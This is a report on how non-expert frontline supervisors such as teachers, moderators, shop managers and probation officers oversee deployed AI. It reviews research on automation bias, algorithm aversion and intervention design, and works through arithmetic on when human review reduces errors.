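# Preparing non-expert frontline supervisors to intervene on deployed AI

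## Who supervises AI at the front line, and what they can do

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) often rely on an ordinary employee to notice when it goes wrong. A teacher monitors a tutoring chatbot, a shop manager checks an alert from a face-recognition camera, or a probation officer reads a computed risk score before advising a judge. These frontline supervisors have no technical training in AI, and watching over it has become part of a job they hold for other reasons. Most of them know that job well, which helps them notice errors. A maths teacher, for example, will spot a bad explanation of fractions sooner than a programmer will.

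Researchers call the activity human oversight, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems classed as high-risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law requires it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. "Deliberate" means that someone has assigned the role and trained the person who fills it. Much frontline supervision probably fails that standard, because it began when a product arrived and the job fell to whoever worked nearby.

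### Four scenes

A mathematics teacher with thirty pupils, each using a tutoring chatbot on a laptop, can watch only one screen at a time. Most of the conversations are fine, but the teacher may miss one in which the chatbot keeps asking a pupil to explain an answer he already has right, and he is about to give up. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in which 17 expert tutors supervised a chatbot in five UK secondary schools. The tutors' most common reason for changing its messages, behind 44.3% of edits, was to adjust the pace before the pupil lost patience.

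Whether a teacher has a chatbot to supervise now depends on the school district. In September 2026 New York City blocked AI for roughly 600,000 pupils up to eighth grade and limited high school students to specific uses. Los Angeles barred it from school devices for the 2026–27 school year, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). The EDU Ledger's *Why Schools Are Rolling Back AI Access* reports that some New York high school students will still take part in monitored pilots, and it also mentions compulsory lessons in AI literacy. Even under a strict ban, teachers have AI to supervise, because generative AI is now built into Google Search, Canva and PowerPoint (Klein, 2026, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*). Los Angeles has resorted to telling pupils not to interact with the AI summaries in their search results.

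Volunteer moderators on the discussion site Reddit review a queue of posts and comments that users have reported or automatic filters have caught. One of these filters, AutoModerator, matches text against patterns that each community sets. Moderators can approve an item, remove it, mark it as spam or lock the thread. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 of these moderators and found that most regularly leave the queue to read the surrounding conversation or look up the poster's history, because the flagged item alone isn't enough to decide.

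AutoModerator is crude compared with the language models that large platforms have adopted. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting, such models had already replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, and the company planned for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. Meta has promised that "experts" will oversee and evaluate the AI, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*, but these may not be the thousands of contractors who review flagged posts today.

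On 6 August 2026, Matt Arnold was waiting at a self-service checkout in the Sainsbury's supermarket in East Dulwich, London, for someone to approve his alcohol purchase when two managers told him to leave because the cameras had flagged him. The store used Facewatch, which compares the faces of people coming in with a watchlist and alerts staff to possible matches. In Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*, Facewatch says that its alert was correct and that the store mishandled it. Sainsbury's also blames human error, while assuring customers that a trained manager reviews every match. If both companies are right, the failure happened during the manager's review or just after it.

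In February, before the Arnold incident, staff at another Sainsbury's branch mistook Warren Rajah for someone Facewatch had flagged. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected* reports that the chain had the system in 55 branches and planned to install it in up to 150 more before Christmas.

Dutch probation officers used risk scores from a program called OxRec to help judge whether suspects were likely to offend again. The probation service used the algorithm in some 44,000 cases a year, and judges relied on the resulting reports when they set sentences or considered early release. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that government inspectors found the system was wrong 20% of the time. According to NL Times (2026), this was partly because the service had applied the formula for prisoners to suspects and vice versa. The inspectors also objected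 to the model's use of old Swedish data. Seena Fazel, the psychiatrist who led its development, disputes that criticism and says researchers had revised the model for the Dutch population. The service has since paused OxRec, according to a ministry note in Officiële Bekendmakingen (2026), the Dutch government's publications site.

Three other parties have a stake in what these supervisors do. The vendor, which EU law calls the provider, builds or supplies the system. The employing organisation, which EU law calls the deployer, uses the system and employs the supervisor. Facewatch and Sainsbury's fit these roles neatly, but Reddit does not, because the platform supplies the queue while unpaid volunteers supervise and configure part of the filter themselves. The third party is the person affected, whether pupil, poster, shopper or suspect. This person may not know that a system is involved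 until something goes wrong, and correcting the mistake can be tedious. Facewatch, for example, asked Rajah for a picture of himself and a photograph of his passport.

### Forms of intervention

An intervention is any act that changes what the AI does or what results from it. The table orders interventions from mildest to strongest by how much of the system's work the supervisor displaces.

| Intervention | What the supervisor does | Example |
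|---|---|---|
| Correcting | Changes part of an output | A tutor deletes an emoji from a drafted message |
| Overriding | Replaces one output or decision with their own | A moderator approves a post that the filter held back |
| Escalating | Passes the case to someone with more authority or knowledge | A shop manager rings head office before approaching a customer |
| Taking over | Does the rest of the task by hand | A teacher closes the chatbot and works through the problem with the pupil |
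| Pausing | Suspends the system for a time | A store switches off face-match alerts while it looks into a complaint |
| Stopping | Shuts the system down until someone decides to restart it | A worker hits the stop button on a factory robot |

Escalation is hard to rank by strength, because it changes little by itself but can lead to a shutdown. Stronger interventions do not always have larger consequences. Overriding one risk score can affect how long somebody stays in prison, while pausing a chatbot may delay a class by ten minutes.

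In both real cases above, the decision to pause the system came from above the front line. Sainsbury's asks Facewatch to suspend the system in a store when a customer complains, and the probation organisations paused OxRec after the inspectors reported. The store manager and the probation officer could decline to act on an individual output, but neither account describes them as able to halt the system.

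### Approving every output, or watching and stepping in

Supervisors work under one of two basic arrangements: they must approve every output, or they watch the system and can step in. If they do nothing, the output is blocked under the first arrangement and goes through under the second.

The LearnLM trial used the first arrangement. A tutor had to approve, edit or replace each message before a pupil saw it. Tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, and the median edit altered only 59 characters. Pupils did at least as well as those who chatted with a human tutor alone. The tutors later reviewed their edits and rewrites and found no harmful content and five factual errors, 0.1% of all drafts. As the LearnLM Team describe it, the review covered only messages that tutors had changed, so the count would not include errors in drafts they had approved unchanged.

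Approval also takes attention. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline cases or areas where they had worked out that the AI was weak.

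A teacher supervising thirty laptops can only watch and step in. This lets one person cover far more, but a bad message reaches the pupil before the teacher has seen it.

Supervision can also happen live or afterwards. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a guide from its data protection supervisor, treats live supervision as the most consequential kind, since a person can still act before the output takes effect. Reviewing logs later is too late for that, but it can reveal problems that no single case shows. A teacher who reads the week's transcripts may notice that the chatbot wears out the same four pupils every time. In the Dutch probation service, an officer with one file could hardly have noticed the swapped formulas, which inspectors found by looking at the whole system. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight of single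 outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which developers or others study performance over days or weeks and change the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. A frontline supervisor mostly works in real time and passes what they notice to the people responsible for the other two kinds.

### Errors in both directions

A missed intervention occurs when the AI is wrong and the supervisor lets the output stand, as when a probation officer copies a mistaken risk score into the report. A needless intervention occurs when the AI is right and the supervisor overrides or stops it, as when a moderator restores a post that the filter had correctly removed. A supervisor who stops everything will never miss an error, but will do harm through needless interventions. Gaube and colleagues therefore reserve their most demanding level of effectiveness for people who catch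 wrong outputs and leave good ones alone.

In the East Dulwich case, according to the vendor, the alert was correct, presumably about somebody else, but staff acted on it against the wrong man. On that account, the case fits neither description, and supervisors evidently need to be prepared to handle correct outputs too.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, over contrary evidence. Arnold's full trolley and scanned loyalty card were such evidence, as he pointed out himself. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. Experiments have documented both. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that it is rational to turn one's attention to other things when a system nearly always works. If nothing bad happens for a while, this becomes a habit.

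### Four conditions for effective supervision

Sterz and her colleagues argue that a person's supervision can reduce risk only if they meet four conditions. They must know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it ("epistemic access"). They must be able to affect the system or its results ("causal power"). They must be in a fit state to decide on an action and carry it out ("self-control"), and they must want to do the job properly ("fitting intentions").

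The Dutch probation officer had the necessary power on paper but lacked knowledge. Under Reclassering Nederland's entry in the government's register of algorithms, *Netherlands probation service*, every decision stays with the professional. But an officer who does not know that the program is using the wrong formula has no particular reason to doubt the score. The service also told its staff that their own judgement was about as reliable as a coin flip, according to Privacy-Web, and the inspectors feared that officers would adopt the results too easily. The inspectors did not investigate how often officers or judges actually followed bad advice, so that is unknown.

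In the classroom, the missing condition may be the power to intervene. A teacher in Los Angeles can see an AI summary on a pupil's screen and know that it is wrong and that the district forbids its use, but have no control that removes it. Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference. A stop button that does not work is one, and so is an objection form that nobody reads.

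The Reddit moderator has the tools to act and knows the community's rules, but may still start acting on items before judging them properly, for example late at night, after a day of paid work and sixty obvious spam items in a row. Sterz and colleagues count this as a loss of self-control, even though the moderator is sober and willing. Their own example is a job overseeing driverless cars that is so dull that anybody's mind would wander.

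Supervisors who rely on a system to meet a target have a conflict of interest when they are also supposed to check it, even if they mean no harm. Sainsbury's credits its Facewatch trials with a 46% fall in theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour. A manager under pressure to deliver figures like that has a reason to act on an alert quickly and less reason to question it. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that the East Dulwich managers thought this way.

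The four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough in a given workplace. They do conclude firmly that knowledge, power and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On this argument, an employer that withholds any of the three and then attributes a failure to human error is blaming someone who was never in a position to prevent it.

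### How many supervisors have had training

In July 2025, 61% of American teachers surveyed used AI tools at least a little, up from 34% in December 2023. Training has followed more slowly. Heubeck (2026) reports in *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* that the share of teachers with no AI training fell from almost 60% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 42% the following winter. In the latest of those surveys, 22% had attended several sessions and 9% received ongoing training.

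Much of this training covers using AI, which is a different skill from supervising it. At the Connecticut high school that Heubeck describes, administrators began with lesson planning, scheduling and emails to parents, and found it harder to move on to using AI in teaching. Guidance is even scarcer than training. *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (Langreo, 2026) reports on a Gallup and Walton Family Foundation poll of 2,069 teachers, conducted in February and March 2026, in which 82% had received no formal guidance on applying AI to their work and 34% had received none of any kind. In the same poll, 69% had received no guidance on using AI for one-to-one instruction or tutoring, which is the situation of the teacher with thirty laptops.

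## How supervisors miss AI errors and overrule correct outputs

Experiments going back to the 1990s suggest that people can't be relied on to catch a system's errors, even when warned that it makes them, and that the same people may reject a good part of its correct work. The lack of training therefore matters more than it would if a warning were enough.

### How attention drifts away from a reliable system

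Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on complacency and bias, which psychologists had mostly studied separately, and argued that attention is central to both. Roughly, people turn to other tasks and check the system less as it proves reliable, and when they do check, its output influences how they interpret the situation.

Supervisors can miss AI errors when they have other tasks to do. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe an early experiment by Parasuraman and others in which non-pilots steered a simulated plane and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. The system sometimes failed, and the participants had to notice and take over. They caught over 70% of faults when they monitored the engines by hand, but far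 fewer when the system did the monitoring while they handled the other two tasks. Participants who only had to watch the automation showed no such drop.

Frontline supervisors always have other work to do, and taking it away might not be enough to keep their attention on the AI. In a simulator study by Casner and Schooler, pilots thought more about unrelated matters when the automation did more of the flying and they did not need to interact with it.

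Supervisors then check less as the system proves reliable. Gouraud and colleagues cite several studies in which operators looked at the raw information less often with automation than under manual control. Tutors can easily do the same. At the rate of factual errors that tutors recorded in the LearnLM trial, a tutor would read about 700 messages between errors. After the first few hundred, it is hard to keep reading every line as if it might be wrong.

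Finally, a wrong output can affect how a supervisor interprets what they are reviewing. A moderator who opens a post labeled "harassment" is looking for harassment and may mistake a sarcastic joke between friends for it. The moderator may never look at the rest of the conversation, or may read it and give it too little weight. A reminder to check would help with the first problem but probably not the second.

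Experience offers limited protection. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. They also found automation bias in experts, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

### Missing alerts and wrong instructions

Supervisors can miss a needed intervention through what researchers call omission and commission errors. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong output, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. A Reddit moderator makes an omission error by never seeing an abusive thread because AutoModerator left it out of the queue, and a commission error by removing a harmless post because the filter flagged it.

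In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors in one experiment. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, press a button whenever their plane passed a marker on a map, and respond when a gauge went into the red. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always right.

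Across 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong prompt for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with only 0.18 for students without it. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

These students' questionnaire answers suggest that they underrated the aid rather than trusting it too much. They estimated that it gave notice of about 81% of events, when the actual figure was 94%. Yet they followed it even when it contradicted instruments that they knew to be accurate. Users who read a notice under a chatbot saying that it can make mistakes learn roughly what these students already believed.

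Students with the aid nevertheless did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for those without it. An employer who looked only at these totals could reasonably call the aid a success. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation, which helps while it is correct and hurts when it fails, to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. One of Skitka's results fits the attention account less well. The aid did not improve the students' joystick tracking, so any attention they withdrew from the gauges apparently did not go to tracking.

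In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared the effects of wrong and missing advice the first time a decision aid failed after a long run of correct advice. Wrong advice did more damage, probably because people notice when expected advice is missing and work the problem out themselves. This doesn't help with alarms and filters, because a missing alert looks exactly like the absence of a problem.

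The mix of errors that supervisors of current AI face depends on the product. A face-recognition camera can flag the wrong shopper or fail to flag the right one. A tutoring chatbot rarely fails to answer and usually produces something fluent, so the teacher mostly faces wrong advice. The teacher also lacks the always-correct gauges that were available in the older cockpit experiments, so those experiments, if anything, overstate how easily a supervisor could check the AI.

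### After a visible mistake

Supervisors may keep following a system even after watching it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had 26 volunteers follow a guide robot to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot navigated badly on the way. The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm, and the robot pointed towards an exit. All 26 followed its directions, although they could have left by the door they had come in through. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

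The volunteers were in an unfamiliar building and could plausibly have assumed that an emergency robot was programmed with the locations of the exits. A shop manager who has worked in the same store for ten years has much more knowledge to rely on. Still, half of the volunteers had seen the robot get lost a few minutes earlier, and it made no difference to what they did.

Other experiments found the reverse. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed people an algorithm making forecasts, and those who saw it err became less willing to use it, even when it outperformed human forecasters. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Visible mistakes evidently have no single predictable effect, so an organisation can't count on early failures to teach its staff the right amount of caution.

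### Which errors people catch in AI output

A large recent experiment used material closer to what language models produce. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave each of 2,784 online crowdworkers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that, "according to the AI", was the company's emissions for a certain year and category, and the workers had to mark it correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on such tables. They scored each person on the last seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a right one.

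In an experiment cited by the International AI Safety Report 2026, half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the rest only had to click. Those who had to type let more errors stand, which the paper's abstract emphasises. But they also made fewer needless changes, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. In a second analysis that adjusted for age, attitudes and other differences, accuracy was about the same in both groups. The extra typing made people more reluctant to intervene but did not clearly make them worse reviewers.

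One table may have influenced this result. Its figure for the phone company BlackBerry was correct, but workers had to know two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to see why, and only 21% judged it correctly. Since nearly everyone who intervened on this table was wrong, anything that discouraged intervention would have raised the score.

The kind of error affected how many errors workers caught far more than the typing did. Workers caught 82% of figures with a mistake in the digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong row or column. They caught 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as an emission, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong figure and 55 on those with a right one, so they had not simply clicked past the difficult cases.

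Beck and colleagues also offered a cash bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers, which had no meaningful effect. It also made no difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. This seems to conflict with the idea that people relax as a system proves reliable, but three tables give people little to judge a system by, and the researchers acknowledge that their task may have been too short for such effects to appear.

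A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. The more sceptical workers were more accurate because they let fewer errors through, although they also changed more correct figures. More than half of the scored figures in this experiment were wrong, which favours suspicious people. The result is therefore weak support for appointing sceptics to supervise a product that is nearly always right.

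### The cost of overruling correct outputs

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 10 of them are wrong. A supervisor who wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones will make about 50 needless interventions and can prevent at most 10 errors. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. Stopping one dangerous message to a pupil is worth needlessly rewording 50 others, but preventing one error may not be worth wrongly clearing 50 shoppers or deleting 50 innocent posts.

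Overruling a correct output can also be catastrophic. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) used records from 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers and had introduced a job test to rate applicants. Managers could still hire against the test's recommendation. When they faced similar applicants, managers who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner. This is evidence against a common defence of overruling a machine, that the person knows something it doesn't. If managers had been acting on something valuable they saw in interviews,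 those who overruled the test more often should have hired better staff. The researchers concluded that managers often overruled it because they were biased or mistaken.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions about products. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but they helped with products whose sales were still growing and hurt with older ones. The tool has less sales history to learn from when a product is newer, so a merchant's knowledge of the trade adds more there than it does for an older product with plenty of data.

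The two studies show that experience in a job and a real stake in the result do not guarantee that a person's overrides will be improvements. But both concern statistical tools that make predictions from records, and both measure success by something the employer can count. Neither is evidence of how well a teacher overrules a chatbot's explanation of fractions, where the teacher may well know better than the system.

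### Cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues tested the same people for both errors. They compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that could be right or wrong, and that they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst. After seeing the advice, they could change their answer.

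On the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, and the public did so 9.0% of the time. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, cadets in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. The researchers conclude that whatever protected the cadets against bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

The second pair of figures is probably too high because the percentages appear to include all the easier rounds with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A cadet who identified the plane correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice. If the reported figure included only real rejections, and the advice was right about half the time, as the random assignment implies, cadets would have rejected almost nine out of ten correct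 recommendations, which seems unlikely.

The result on wrong advice is firmer. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and members of the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets also changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of rounds) than when they read that it was still being tested (4.6%). This information made little difference to members of the public.

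The cadets' education may explain this, but they also differed from the public in other ways. They were better at the task before they received any advice, scoring 77% in the practice rounds. The public scored 52%, which is close to chance with two options. People who are nearly guessing have little reason to defend their answers, but the gap remained after a statistical adjustment that included practice scores. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot.

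### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory AI

Supervisors can miss AI errors and overrule correct outputs at the same time. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for a European Commission Joint Research Centre study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers could pay the professionals according to how the applicants they chose had performed.

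About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either system.

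Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, not automation bias, but their results look more mixed. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic one they favoured men. They ignored much of the advice, but its bias still influenced them. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, warns that human oversight alone may even perpetuate discrimination.

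The experiment also gave the professionals very little chance to override well. They saw six facts about each applicant, and the AI based its advice on the same facts, except that the fair version left out gender and nationality. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they added value by judging an applicant's particular circumstances and softer qualities, which the experiment had left out. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. They said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on them to prevent discrimination.

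### Call workers who resisted wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied people who did considerably better. Call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect a social worker should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used government records to score each case from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to be removed from home, it marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

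The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros, so the tool had shown workers scores that were too low or too high. Most were only slightly off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had done in 11,802 cases, including those from before the tool was introduced.

The workers took the tool into account but also used their own judgment. They sent 58% of the cases in its mandatory-investigation category for investigation before it was introduced, and 71% afterwards. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one displayed, and only about 30% of the others. What social workers found on their visits suggests that these decisions were right. They offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores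 had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

Workers had more trouble with scores that were too high. They referred 66% of all cases marked as mandatory for investigation, including 57% of those marked by mistake. Outside the highest range of scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable sign that workers corrected for overestimates. People understandably lean towards investigating when a child may be in danger, but each needless investigation sends a social worker to a family's home.

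A good supervisor may correct many of the errors a fault causes without discovering the fault. Nothing in the study suggests that the workers realised the tool was broken. They disagreed with it case by case, based on what they knew about each family. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have found the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, but they add that workers might instead have trusted the display and stopped consulting the original records.

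### Volunteers, students and people doing their own jobs

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people performing tasks outside their normal work, as the table shows. The studies in real workplaces all involve predictions made from records.

| Study | Who took part | Setting | What they could check the machine against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 80 students | Flight simulation | Gauges and a map that were always right |
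| Robinette and colleagues | 26 volunteers | Staged emergency | The door they had come in through |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 crowdworkers | Paid online task | The original table and written rules |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | Online survey | A picture of the aircraft and a guide |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 recruiters and bankers | Simulated version of their work | The same facts that the AI used |
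| Hoffman, Kahn and Li | Managers at 15 firms | Own job | Their own impression of applicants |
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | Merchants at a car-parts retailer | Own job | Their knowledge of the products |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Child-welfare call workers | Own job | The call itself and the county's records |

The crowdworkers are borderline non-experts. They had typically completed over 500 earlier tasks on the same platform, so they were used to checking data for money, even if emissions accounting was unfamiliar. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) point out in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that studies disagree about whether experts in a field show automation bias, even when the studies share the same basic setup, in which a system makes one suggestion and a person accepts or rejects it.

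The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly used diagnosis, such as finding a fault in a cockpit, where there is a fact to discover. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly used forecasts of what people will do, where humans and machines are both often wrong. On this view, the greater risk for a moderator is following a filter too readily, while for a hiring manager it is overruling a test too freely. This is a rough guide at best, because the Dutch probation officers were dealing with forecasts, and the inspectors feared they would adopt them too easily.

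### What the call workers had

The obvious explanation for why some overrides help is that the supervisor has information independent of the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues list it first. In their study, workers could look up a family's correct record of past contact with the authorities even when the tool counted that contact as zero. The merchants' results also fit this explanation, since their overrides helped where they probably knew things missing from the tool's data. Gaudeul's professionals had almost no information of their own to add, and they gained nothing from their overrides.

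Yet Skitka's students also had independent information, which they knew was perfectly accurate, and they still followed most of the wrong prompts. The difference may be due to how the information reached them. To check a prompt, a student had to look away from a moving target and read a gauge. A call worker hears the allegation as part of the job, and so learns a good deal about the case without deciding to check anything. The nearest equivalent for a teacher would be to read the pupil's own working as well as the chatbot's summary of it.

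The call workers also had time to look at the records and could disagree with the tool. They needed a supervisor's approval to close a mandatory case, but the county never expected them to follow every score. The tool estimated long-term risk, while the decision also depended on what the caller had said and whether anyone had recently investigated the family. So a worker could go against the score without having to show that it was wrong.

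Finally, they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records and what a worrying case looked like. The Dutch probation service, by contrast, had given its officers reason to doubt their own judgement.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test any of these explanations separately, because they studied decisions that workers had already made. They particularly wonder about the last explanation, because call workers who joined after August 2016 have never done the job without a score on the screen. Nobody knows whether these workers would resist a wrong score as well as their longer-serving colleagues did.

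## Deciding what a frontline supervisor can be asked to catch

The Allegheny call workers had their own information about each family, time to look at it and long practice in making the decision. An employing organisation can check for advantages like these before it names anyone supervisor. For each kind of error it wants caught, it should answer five questions:

1. Can the person see the error, using information that the AI did not supply?
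2. Is there time to act before the harm happens?
3. How many cases arrive, and how long does each one take to check?
4. Can anyone undo the harm afterwards?
5. When the person and the AI disagree, is the person usually right?

A supervisor may be able to catch some of a product's errors but not others. A maths teacher can see that a chatbot got a fraction wrong, but probably can't see that it gives worse explanations to pupils who write in broken English, because that pattern only shows up across hundreds of conversations. Supervisors may also miss errors they have the information to catch. The crowdworkers checking emissions figures often failed to apply rules that were on their screens.

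The other answers matter more when no one can undo the harm. A moderator can restore a wrongly deleted post the next morning, usually with little lasting harm. An apology does much less for a shopper whom staff have ordered out of a shop in front of their neighbours, so someone has to get that decision right before staff act.

### A moderator with 2,000 decisions a day

Arithmetic can show whether a review is likely to do more good than harm. In this invented example, an AI system makes 2,000 moderation decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 20 errors. One moderator has six hours to check all 2,000 decisions, or 10.8 seconds for each. She catches 60% of the errors, which is 12, and wrongly overturns 2% of the 1,980 correct decisions, which is about 40. Her review leaves the site with about 48 errors instead of 20, because she missed 8 and added about 40.

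She was right in 97.6% of cases, which would look good in an appraisal, but the AI alone was right in 99%. She disagreed with it about 52 times and was right in only 12 of those, or 23%.

To prevent as many errors as she introduces, she would have to make no more than 12 needless overrides among the 1,980 correct decisions, a rate of about 0.6%. Even with 39.6 needless overrides, preventing 12 errors is worthwhile if a missed error does at least 3.3 times as much harm as a needless override. That is plausible for threats of violence, where a needless override means wrongly removing somebody's joke, but much less plausible for spam. An organisation could therefore have her check the AI's decisions about threats but not those about spam.

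The general rule is that review reduces total harm when

*p* × *c* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *N*

where *p* is the share of AI decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors the supervisor catches, and *f* the share of correct decisions she overturns. *M* is the harm from a missed error and *N* the harm from a needless override. The employer has to estimate *c* and *f* for its own staff, for instance by planting known errors among real cases.

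This test becomes harder to pass as the AI improves. If only one decision in 1,000 were wrong, the same moderator would have to keep her needless overrides below 0.06%, assuming both kinds of mistake did equal harm. If an organisation switches to a more accurate model but leaves its review procedure unchanged, its reviewers may now do more harm than good, even though they are working as well as before.

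### Checking only the doubtful cases

The same moderator does far better if she sees fewer cases. Suppose the system attaches a confidence score to each decision, and the 200 least certain cases contain 12 of the 20 errors. She now has 108 seconds for each case, enough to open the conversation and look up the poster's history. If she catches 85% of those 12 errors and still overturns 2% of the correct decisions she reviews, the total number of wrong decisions falls to about 14.

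| | No review | All 2,000 decisions | The 200 least certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each decision | – | 10.8 seconds | 108 seconds |
| AI errors left standing | 20 | 8 | 9.8 |
| Needless overrides | 0 | 39.6 | 3.8 |
| Total errors | 20 | 47.6 | 13.6 |

She is now right in almost three-quarters of her disagreements with the AI, mostly because more of the cases she sees are really wrong.

The improvement depends on the confidence scores. If the scores were unrelated to errors, the 200 selected cases would contain about 2 errors, and her review would raise the total to about 22. With these detection rates, her review helps only if the selection contains at least 5 errors. Even a good selection leaves out the 8 errors about which the system was confident, and she will never see those unless a user complains or someone samples the remaining cases.

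### Rare events and the Pennsylvania weapons detector

Looking for something very rare creates a different problem, because even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. A weapons detector might catch 99% of guns and raise a false alarm for only one in 10,000 harmless sightings. If one sighting in a million involves a real gun, a million sightings will produce about one true alert and 100 false ones. A school of 1,000 pupils who each pass a sensor five times a day would reach a million sightings in 200 school days, so its staff would deal with a false alarm about every second school day.

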